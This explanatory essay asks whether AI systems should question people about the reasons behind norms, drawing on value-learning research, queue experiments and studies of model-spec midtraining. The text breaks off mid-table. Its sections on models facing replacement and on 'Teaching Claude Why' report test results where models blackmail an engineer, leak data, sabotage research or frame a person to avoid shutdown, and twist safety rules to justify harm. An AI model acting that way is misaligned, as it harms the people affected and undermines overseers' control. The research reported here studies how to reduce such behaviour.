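# When an AI Should Ask People for the Reasons Behind Their Norms

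## Norms, their reasons, and what watching behaviour leaves open

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another, and they disapprove when someone breaks it. Queuing at a bus stop is a norm, and so is taking off one's shoes at the door of some homes. People rarely write norms down, so an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works among people has to learn most of them in other ways, often by watching. Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies methods for inferring what people want or approve of from their behaviour, choices or statements.

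An AI system can observe what people do, but not their reasons for doing it. Two people who follow the same norm for different reasons may disagree about what to do in an unusual case. A system that has to act in such a case can guess or ask someone. Researchers are still working out how much learning the reasons improves a system's behaviour in new situations, and when asking is worth the trouble it causes.

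Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of (Olson and Forbus, 2022, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*). Cheating, for example, is common, but few people think it permissible. Someone who only watches behaviour can confuse the two. In the paper's example, a child on a first visit to a Texas Roadhouse restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and looks round for someone to object. Nobody does, but the child still cannot tell whether throwing shells is obligatory there or optional. A norm in the sense defined above is always at least injunctive, meaning that somebody minds when it is broken.

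### What "why" can ask for

Someone who asks why a norm exists may want to know one of three things. The first is how the norm arose. A family might take off their shoes at the door because they came from a village with unpaved lanes and kept the habit. The second is what the norm does now, such as keeping grit off a wooden floor. The third is its justification, meaning whatever a person who holds the norm would offer in its defence and would accept as grounds for an exception. These answers can differ within one household. A habit that began with mud may now prevent conflict with a neighbour, while the host defends it as a matter of respect.

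The history is the least useful of these for deciding new cases. It may hint at a purpose, but the state of a village lane fifty years ago doesn't determine whether someone can wear clean shoes indoors today. Present effects help more, since a robot can use them to predict what would change if people dropped the norm. But a norm has many effects, such as wearing out socks, and people care about only some of them. The justification identifies which ones, so it matters most when a robot has to work out whether people would approve of an unfamiliar act. Knowing the effects then helps the robot notice when hosts are mistaken about what their norm achieves. The "reason" for a norm therefore means its purpose or justification, and doesn't include its history.

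*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reasons people give can serve as justifications even if, as some theories hold, those reasons seldom motivate behaviour. A system that is meant to act on a justified basis therefore still needs them.

### Shoes at the door

A household robot sees that everyone who comes in takes off their shoes. The reason could be that shoes bring in dirt, that keeping them on would disrespect a custom of the house, or that hard footsteps disturb the neighbour below. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one of these is right. Based on what it knows of other homes, suppose the robot gives dirt a probability of 0.5, custom 0.3 and noise 0.2.

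| Reason | Probability | Ordinary visit | Clean hard-soled shoes indoors | Muddy soft-soled shoes indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.5 | Shoes off | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Respect for custom | 0.3 | Shoes off | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Noise | 0.2 | Shoes off | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

On ordinary visits, people are expected to behave the same way under all three reasons, so watching more of these visits does not help the robot tell the reasons apart. Suppose that under each reason a visitor takes off their shoes with probability 0.95, since guests occasionally forget. Ten visits in a row with shoes off then have a probability of about 0.6, whether the reason is dirt, custom or noise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to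 add up to one. Since the three figures are equal, the robot's probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they would stay there even after a thousand such visits.

The robot may be very sure of the norm but still quite unsure what to do. If it is asked to carry in clean hard-soled shoes and put them on a guest, the probability that the host would object is 0.5. If the shoes are muddy and soft-soled, the probability is 0.8.

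An unusual visit would help identify the reason. Suppose a guest walked in wearing clean hard-soled shoes and the host said nothing. If such silence had a probability of 0.9 when the reason was dirt and 0.1 under either of the other reasons, the probability of dirt would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But a watcher rarely sees such visits, because people usually follow the norm.

Researchers often state problems of this sort in terms of a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes or actions that stands for what a person wants. The score depends on features, which are measurable aspects of a situation. For the host it might be

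R = −(a × dirt) − (b × disrespect) − (c × noise),

where the weights a, b and c give the importance of each feature. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: it starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. Here the method stalls. Taking off one's shoes reduces dirt, disrespect and noise all at once, so any set of non-negative weights with at least one above zero makes it the best action, provided that taking them off costs nothing.

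The difficulty is general. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, describes what Ng and Russell (2000) called "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions would make any observed behaviour optimal. Real people also make mistakes, which widens the set further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act so as to frustrate their own wishes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) therefore concludes that an algorithm needs extra "normative assumptions" to infer values from behaviour. The problem with the shoes is milder but in one way harder to resolve, because even if the robot assumes that its hosts are perfectly sensible, the three reasons explain their behaviour equally well.

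### What agents learn by watching

Passive learning can still achieve a fair amount. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that learn norms from other agents' conduct, with no punishments to guide them. The agents live in a small world with apple orchards, territories and a river that gets polluted. Three experienced agents follow five norms, one of which requires cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watches for 300 steps and must work out which of 68 candidate rules are in force.

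The method, Bayesian rule induction, treats each candidate as a hypothesis. A norm is formally a function that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. For each candidate the newcomer works out how an agent bound by that rule would plan, and from this how probable the observed move would be. It then updates:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm).

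If an agent walks past ripe apples on someone else's land, a property rule explains its behaviour better than a desire only to collect apples, so the newcomer judges the rule more likely. The newcomer also assumes that the same norms apply to everyone, so it can pool evidence from the whole group and doesn't have to model what each agent believes about the rules.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that adjust habits by trial and error needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase their cleaner to comply and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist. Its average confidence in the duty was only 0.4 at the end.

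The newcomer more often made the opposite error of accepting rules that weren't real. With all five norms in force, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly one in three. A quarter of the way through, 47% had been real. With more watching, the newcomer found more true norms but added even more false ones. Some of the false rules overlapped with real norms, and others reflected accidents of the environment. For example, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer inferred that doing so was forbidden. This is the shoes problem one level down, since the observed behaviour fits several rules and no case distinguishes between them.

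None of the 68 candidate norms contains a reason. An agent that learns from these candidates could become certain that shoes come off at the door, yet be unable to represent whether this is to keep out dirt or to reduce noise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note in closing that, unlike their agents, people also reason about what a norm is for, and adapt it to new circumstances or decide when following it makes sense.

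Large language models have read a great deal about human customs, so *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on norms they could not have read about. A model enters a simulated café or shop, pursues its own errands for 200 steps, and sees a red cross appear on anyone who breaks a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. In later test visits, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. The models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept following a false rule through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it without penalty, and gave the rule up only when it was itself penalised for something else. The test does not measure the value of knowing the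 reason for a norm, because the researchers told the model only the norm itself, and these norms have no useful reason behind them.

An earlier experiment comes closer to measuring how many motives can hide behind one piece of behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Their proposers were simulated people, with settings chosen to bring the group's play close to a dataset of 5,950 human demands and replies. Each proposer had two hidden traits: how much it cared about wealth as against fairness, and how much weight w it gave to its own values as against the norm it had gathered from earlier responses. Its demand was

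demand = w × (what its values favour) + (1 − w) × (what the norm suggests).

Proposers can make the same demand while giving the norm different weight. In an invented example, the norm is to demand 550 out of 1,000, and three proposers all demand 600. The first ignores the norm and has values that favour 600. The second has values that favour 650 and gives values and norm equal weight. The third has values that favour 750 but puts only a quarter of the weight on them. If the norm then shifts to 700, their demands become 600, 675 and about 713.

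An observing program checked all 19,392 combinations of the two traits to find those that best fitted the demands it had seen. After only the first few rounds, an average of 69.2 combinations tied for the best fit. The program could already predict the next demand closely, but most of its estimates of the traits would have failed under a different norm. With longer observation, the share of cases with a single best combination rose, then levelled off at about 60%.

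Asking worked better than watching alone. After observing ten rounds, the program had a unique answer in 57.4% of cases. This rose to 86.7% when it went on to play further rounds itself, accepting or rejecting offers to steer the proposer into unfamiliar situations, which took 8.2 extra rounds on average. When it instead asked counterfactual questions ("what would you demand next if your opponent had rejected that offer instead of accepting it?"), it had a unique answer in 83.5% of cases and needed an average of only 1.8 questions.

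Those figures overstate how well both watching and asking would work in practice. The program had the exact formula behind the proposers' choices, which no household robot will have, and ambiguity still remained. The simulated proposers also answered hypothetical questions without error, whereas Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that real people may find it taxing to imagine themselves back in a particular round. The questions worked by eliciting behaviour in situations that had not come up in ordinary play, and none of them asked the proposers for a reason.

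### Preferences and what lies behind them

Much of value learning uses only preferences, in the economist's sense of an ordering of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is not enough, because a preference records only that one option is better than another. People arrive at their orderings by applying richer concepts such as honesty, health or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Preferences are thus constructed from values and reasons. A system that has only the orderings, without the reasons behind them, is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse.

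Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch the process in stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept that applies, then weighs the evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. A host who sees a guest's clean hard-soled shoes might judge them harmless to the floor but hard on the neighbour, give the neighbour more weight, and ask the guest to take them off. An observer sees only the decision. One could try to infer the earlier stages by making each concept a feature in a reward function, as in the formula for the shoes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this approach but find it insufficient. Using a single score assumes that people can always trade their values off against one another, and the score does not record why they made a given trade. Some concepts are also hard to treat as simple features. For example, judging whether an act was helpful requires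 working out what the other person was trying to do.

Preferences are appealing partly because they are easier to measure. Gabriel, who has doubts about them, lists among their advantages that machines can get the data they require and that welfare economists have studied them at length. Researchers have often taken this more convenient option. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 79% never defined values. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback, so a lean towards preferences is unsurprising, but the results still show how much of a large research tradition relies on them.

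Observed preferences have the advantage of being easy to measure, but as Gabriel notes, they are informative only about choices people actually face, and a rare emergency may matter more than a hundred routine decisions. Asking people to compare invented options can fill the gap, but there are infinitely many of those. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that nobody can pick the useful ones without some prior idea of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, one has to know that a conflict between truth and kindness would help reveal it. Similarly, a robot that thinks to compare clean hard-soled shoes with muddy soft-soled ones already suspects that dirt and noise matter.

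The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as evidence of what people care about, but object to making them an AI system's ultimate goal. The remaining question, how much a stated reason adds to a handful of well-chosen comparisons, is largely empirical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer an argument about it but no experiment.

### Four kinds of query

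Machines that ask about norms already exist. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists query-based methods in its literature review, alongside statistical and Bayesian ones. Query-based methods actively test whether a norm exists. A query is any question a learning system asks a person, and the robot at the door can choose from four kinds.

The AI can ask for a verdict on a case, such as whether a guest may keep on clean hard-soled shoes. A yes suggests that the reason for the norm is dirt. A no leaves custom and noise as possible reasons, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and asking about muddy soft-soled shoes would distinguish between them.

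The AI can ask which of those two pairs the host would rather have indoors. A host worried about dirt will pick the clean pair, and one worried about noise will pick the soft pair. A host who cares about custom may dislike both equally, and if the question forces them to choose, their answer will be misleading.

The robot can ask which features matter, such as "Does it make a difference how clean the shoes are, or how hard the soles are?" It can apply the answer to every pair of shoes, as long as it asked about the right features.

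The robot can instead ask a why-question, which seeks the reason behind the norm, such as "Why do people take their shoes off here?" Two well-chosen verdicts would distinguish the three reasons on the robot's list just as well, but only the why-question invites the host to give a reason that is not on the list, such as that a child in the house has an allergy and even clean-looking shoes carry pollen.

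## Whether learning the reasons improves generalization

A why-question is worth a host's time only if the answer changes what the robot later does in cases nobody described to it. Researchers call it generalization when a system behaves as intended in situations unlike those in its training. Psychologists have studied whether people use the purpose of a rule to handle unfamiliar cases. In 2026, AI developers ran similar experiments on language models to test whether training that explains the right behaviour works better than training that only demonstrates it.

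### Exceptions to the rule about queues

Nearly everyone can state the rule against cutting in line but makes exceptions to it. For example, a deli customer who drops a spoon can skip the line to ask for a clean one. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) proposed in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition* that people work out such exceptions from the rule's function, which they took to be treating everyone's claim to what they are waiting for as equal. An act respects that function if it is universalizable, meaning things would still go well if everyone in line felt free to do it.

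Their participants watched clips of a video game, so they couldn't be recalling a familiar case. Eight characters stand in line for water, and one or more of them leave the line and go straight to the source. On some maps the source is a single well, which would jam if everyone rushed to it. On others it might be a long stream that all eight can reach at once, so the line serves no purpose. When one character left the line, participants found this acceptable in 28% of trials on maps that needed a line and in 89.1% on maps that did not. None of the 58 participants objected in every clip.

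The gap between the two kinds of map remained after Kwon and colleagues accounted for how long the leavers delayed everyone. They ran a second experiment to address the possibility that participants feared one leaver would prompt many others to follow. The other seven characters had to commit in advance to staying or leaving, so nobody could copy the leaver, and the combined time for all eight was the same in every scene. Participants accepted leaving the line in 19.7% of trials where a line was needed and in 72.1% where it wasn't.

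Some results fit this account less well. In the second experiment, participants objected to leaving a line that served no purpose in about 28% of answers, so the rule still had some influence without a reason behind it. In the first, on the maps that needed a line, acceptance of leaving rose from 28% when one character left to 72% when all eight did, although everyone leaving is what causes the jam. Kwon and colleagues suggest that breaking a norm may seem less serious once others have stopped following it.

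A later study estimated how much of people's judgement the function explains. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, collected moral judgements from 49 people on 39 maps, and simulated what would happen on each map if all eight characters felt free to leave. Each simulated character keeps heading for the water by the shortest path, treating the others as obstacles. The score for a map is

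universalizability = average of (T_queue − T_free) / L,

where T_queue is the total time the eight need if they all queue, T_free is the total if everyone feels free to leave, and L is the time the last character needs when they all queue. The average runs over five simulations. Suppose the eight need 400 steps between them when they queue and 480 when they rush, and the last in line needs 80. The score is then −1.

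The universalizability score alone had a correlation of 0.65 with people's moral judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match. The change in total time that the one person leaving the queue actually caused had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.73. A formula that combined universalizability with four measures of actual outcomes reached 0.89, explaining roughly 79% of the variation in judgements. Without universalizability, it still reached 0.84 and explained roughly 70%. So the function of the rule helps to predict judgements beyond what outcomes predict, but a robot that tracked only outcomes would predict most of what people think about these queues. Universalizability helped to predict the answers of 64% of the participants, and the rest seem to have judged in other ways.

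The function matters most where outcomes are misleading. On one map, a narrow path leads to a well that two characters can use at once. Another character leaves the line and enters the path behind them. The group as a whole finishes sooner and the others lose very little time, yet participants judged the act wrong. If everyone tried it, everyone would be worse off.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, moved from the game to 25 written scenarios about cutting in line at a delicatessen, outside a bathroom and at airport security. One person needs to throw up immediately, another wants to order a sandwich, and a traveller's flight leaves in either twenty minutes or three hours. Participants decided whether cutting was acceptable, and rated how it would affect various people and what would happen if everyone in that situation did it. Approval varied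 by degrees across scenarios, and a patched rule such as "you may cut if you don't want the main service" did not reproduce the pattern. The rating of what would happen if everyone cut correlated most strongly with the verdicts. Rating the effects before giving a verdict, instead of after, made no detectable difference in any scenario.

Awad and colleagues then built a model that uses the scenario to predict the ratings, and the ratings to predict a verdict. According to their 2025 summary of the study, which has the same title, the best version predicted 78.7% of verdicts correctly. XGBoost, a general-purpose prediction method with no built-in theory of moral judgement, scored the same. So for a rule with plenty of verdicts available, modelling people's reasoning was no more accurate than the best standard method. The study did not test whether modelling reasoning would help with a different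 rule, where one would expect reasons to be most useful.

The researchers supplied a function for queues and checked whether it fitted these participants' answers, without asking them what queues are for. Kwon and colleagues point out that people rarely discuss a rule's function in ordinary life either, and suggest that they infer it by considering what everyone bound by the rule could agree to. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea, "virtual bargaining", in which people judge a breach by imagining what those affected would accept. A machine could perhaps infer the purpose of a queue in the same way, without asking anyone. It would have less success inferring why a household removes shoes at the door, because the household could reasonably agree to that norm to keep out dirt, honour a custom or spare the neighbour noise.

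### Giving a model the reasons first

Early machine-learning experiments with explanations had mixed results. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, found that explanations of individual examples greatly improved accuracy on an artificial task designed to require them, but did not improve it on three existing datasets. Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why!*, trained agents in simulated worlds on tasks where several features pointed to the same correct choice. Training the agents to predict explanations too influenced which feature they relied on when the features later pointed to different choices.

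Modern language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Many developers base these examples on a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. But a set of examples can fit several principles, just as ordinary visits fit several reasons for taking off one's shoes.

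Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They had a language model write a large and varied set of documents discussing the specification, including what it requires and why. The Decoder's news report on the work, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, mentions internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies. The model being trained learns from these as ordinary text, as in pretraining, and is then fine-tuned on examples of the behaviour.

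In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues tested what a model would learn from conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Those preferences might reflect a liking for things that are cheap and easy to find, a liking for things associated with America, or no wider principle at all. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, documents based on a different specification each, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

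The two models then generalized differently. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations showed the same tendencies more weakly, so the reasons and the examples worked best together. The Decoder reports that the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both in the same texts was not enough.

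The documents played the same role as the robot's starting probabilities in the shoes example, where no number of ordinary visits could change those probabilities. The cheese conversations were likewise consistent with both affordability and patriotism, so what the model had read beforehand determined which explanation it adopted. For the same reason, the conversations could not have corrected a false explanation. A robot that is told the wrong reason for a norm will extend the norm to the wrong cases, and ordinary observation will not reveal the mistake.

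Models can also learn bad reasons. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on everyday norms of fairness. They fine-tuned separate copies on versions of those norms that another model had inverted. The copies trained on inverted norms justified their choices less by safety and more by self-interest.

### Models facing replacement

Cheese preferences are harmless, so Li and colleagues also tested their method on agentic misalignment, the tendency of a model working as an agent to take harmful actions that protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples, by contrast, were single chat exchanges in which the model had no tools and nothing at stake.

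The specification for this experiment consisted largely of reasons. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Li and colleagues compared their method with a baseline taken from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that trains a model to reason in writing about its specification before it answers. The baseline kept the fine-tuning on examples of such reasoning but omitted the reinforcement learning that follows it in the original. The models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the figures are average rates of harmful behaviour.

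| Model | Starting rate | Deliberative alignment baseline | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also matched ordinary fine-tuning while using about a fortieth as many examples. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many when the examples contained no written reasoning and a tenth as many when they did.

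The advantage shrank as Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well from examples with written reasoning alone as it did with the documents added. Both rates were near zero, so the test could no longer show any remaining difference. A developer with plenty of good examples may therefore gain little from the extra stage. But these examples also contained many reasons, so the result doesn't suggest that examples of behaviour alone would have been enough.

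The table is also limited as evidence about reasons because the models with midtraining had read 41 million more tokens about their specification than the baseline had, covering what to do as well as why. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra detail. One of the researchers also explains, in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, that the Qwen models had already been through chat training when they read the documents. Normally the documents come first, as they did in the cheese experiment.

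### Bare rules, reasons and more rules

Another experiment by Li and colleagues separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of adding detail. They wrote three specifications around the same five core rules. The first stated the rules and what they require, with no explanation. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules to match the length of the second. They then trained Qwen models on each specification, with equal amounts of documents and examples.

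Adding explanations to the rules made the models behave better on the replacement tests, but so did adding more instructions. The case for explanations is therefore weaker than a comparison with the bare rules alone would suggest.

Explanations did reduce one kind of failure, in which models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. The Decoder describes a model that treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was supposedly meant to prevent. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. A plausible reading is that a model given an unexplained rule has to supply the purpose itself, and may choose one that suits what it was about to do anyway. An explanation states the purpose. Subrules leave less room for reinterpretation,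 but they are also unexplained.

For a robot at the door, subrules resemble a series of verdicts, such as no boots, no wet trainers, and clean slippers allowed. Suppose a visitor arrives with a pram whose wheels are wet. The verdicts cover only footwear, but a robot that knows the norm is meant to keep out dirt can work out that it should wipe the wheels. If the host instead says that taking off shoes is a matter of respect, the robot still can't tell whether prams are disrespectful, and a verdict on the pram would help it more. Explanations should help most when they name something the robot can look for in a new case. Li and colleagues' work offers some support for this, since according to The Decoder, concrete guidance did better than general principles such as behaving "like an ethical human".

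### *Teaching Claude Why*

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behaviour out of its own models. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of "honeypot", a test scenario with a built-in temptation. These gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

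In their first attempt, they generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it did not give in to the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, for example to think carefully about the right course of action and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The model again resisted the temptation in every example they kept, but it was now more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, where previously it had often just ignored the opportunity. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives in its response, since they had switched off its private thinking for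 these datasets.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't fully isolate the effect of explanation. The best instructions also told the model to respect established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so responses written under them may have differed in attitude as well as in the amount of explanation.

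The next dataset was less like the test. In the "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma, typically because they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more widely without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests a tiered system in which people still approve the most disruptive measures. Training on three million tokens of such conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

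That broader result matters because training on situations similar to a test can improve the score without changing much else. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the imitation honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

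Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the process that produced the advice, to find out which ones mattered. In a late step, Claude reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, the company's name for its model specification, and rewrites the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full process. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improves the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. So conversations about ethical dilemmas did very little by themselves. The benefit depended on how well the answers expressed the principles, and the same model's first drafts weren't good enough, even when it was instructed to follow the constitution.

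### Reciting principles and holding them

A model might learn to repeat its principles without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this when they trained models on documents about the constitution, using a method much like midtraining. Training on a large set of documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts, so they conveyed reasons as well as actions. Most were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations that had become difficult.

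Models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content. But they also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted after further training on good examples, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe what a character called Claude believes without fully treating those beliefs as its own.

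Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that when researchers adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash, their early midtrained models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers went many weeks without a positive result, and midtraining often damaged the model's other abilities. Their final version improved behaviour on most of four demanding tests, while fine-tuning on example conversations improved it on all four. The description of traits that worked best also explained how to trade one trait off against another and when to set a trait aside. The researchers suspect that these explanations mattered, but did not test their effect separately.

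It is also unclear how long the effects of such training last. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose to behave well and the text explains why they rejected the alternative. It trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose to behave badly. The two copies differed on questions resembling the documents. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, they behaved much the same on most of the realistic tests, and on one benchmark the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

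Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning and that the two kinds of training strengthened each other's effects. Much of the disagreement may arise because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which gave the model practice in applying what it had read. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and its documents told stories about individual choices without setting out a specification. A need for practice would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that documents did far less without examples of the behaviour. Still, the experiments used different models, documents and tests, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the later training. The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues have not tested their method under reinforcement learning.

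### Reasons in the specifications themselves

Developers have had little evidence to help them decide how much to explain in their specifications, and Li and colleagues observe that they have mostly relied on philosophical argument. Anthropic's constitution leans towards explanation, on the hypothesis that a model which understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that a fuller set of explicit rules would constrain it better.

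OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's approach. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described OpenAI's specification as a formal framework for model behaviour. The specification then combined background values with explicit rules. In October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version, which follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It keeps some firm boundaries but drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

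The experiments support adding explanations to rules. They provide less evidence about replacing rules with explanations, because all three specifications that Li and colleagues compared contained the same five rules.

### From written reasons to questions

None of this research on language models involved asking people why they hold a norm. Developers wrote the specifications, and language models expanded them into documents and conversations. The results therefore bear on what a system can do with a reason once it has one. Whether a system should interrupt someone to get a reason depends on further steps, some of which look harder than others given the experiments.

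The developers' reasons were unusually good. They fitted the behaviour they were meant to explain because the same people chose both. In Anthropic's case, a model had also revised the answers against a carefully written text, and without that revision nearly all of the benefit disappeared. A host answering a robot's question at the door will give one unrevised sentence and may not know the real reason.

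These experiments also used far more text than a host's remark would contain. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens to teach a single specification, and Anthropic's largest set of documents about its constitution exceeded 300 million. A household robot would probably keep the remark in memory and consult it when making decisions, as language models do with instructions in a conversation, rather than retrain itself on it. That might well work better than training, since the reason would be available to the model whenever it was relevant, but these experiments did not test it.

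The comparison with subrules raises a more awkward problem for why-questions, because if extra rules improve behaviour about as much as explanations do, a robot could ask for verdicts instead, which are easier to give and check. The evidence for preferring reasons is strongest where a system might twist a rule to suit itself, and where new cases will look very different from old ones.

A direct test would give two systems the same observations of a group and the same amount of people's time. One would ask for verdicts on particular cases, and the other would ask for reasons. Researchers would then compare how well each predicted the group's judgements on exceptions that neither had asked about. The queue experiments already provide much of the material, including 39 maps with graded judgements. The test should also include norms whose purpose people can't easily infer, like the one about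 shoes, because an answer adds the most in those cases.

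## How a system decides whether a question is worth asking

Questions take up people's time, and a host may have to answer one while a guest stands waiting in the doorway. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have weighed such costs against the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from having an answer before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to assistants built on language models. They define it as the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now:

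value of information = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility given that answer) − (best expected utility now).

Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome suits the person, and the sum runs over all the answers the person might give. The system should ask when the value of information exceeds the utility lost by asking. Otherwise it should act on what it already believes.

### A visitor with an ankle brace

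Suppose a visitor arrives in clean, hard-soled shoes that are awkward to take off because she wears an ankle brace. The robot can let her keep the shoes on or ask her to remove them, and its probabilities for the three reasons are the same as before.

| Reason | Probability | Utility if she keeps them on | Utility if she removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.5 | +10 | −2 |
| Respect for custom | 0.3 | −20 | −2 |
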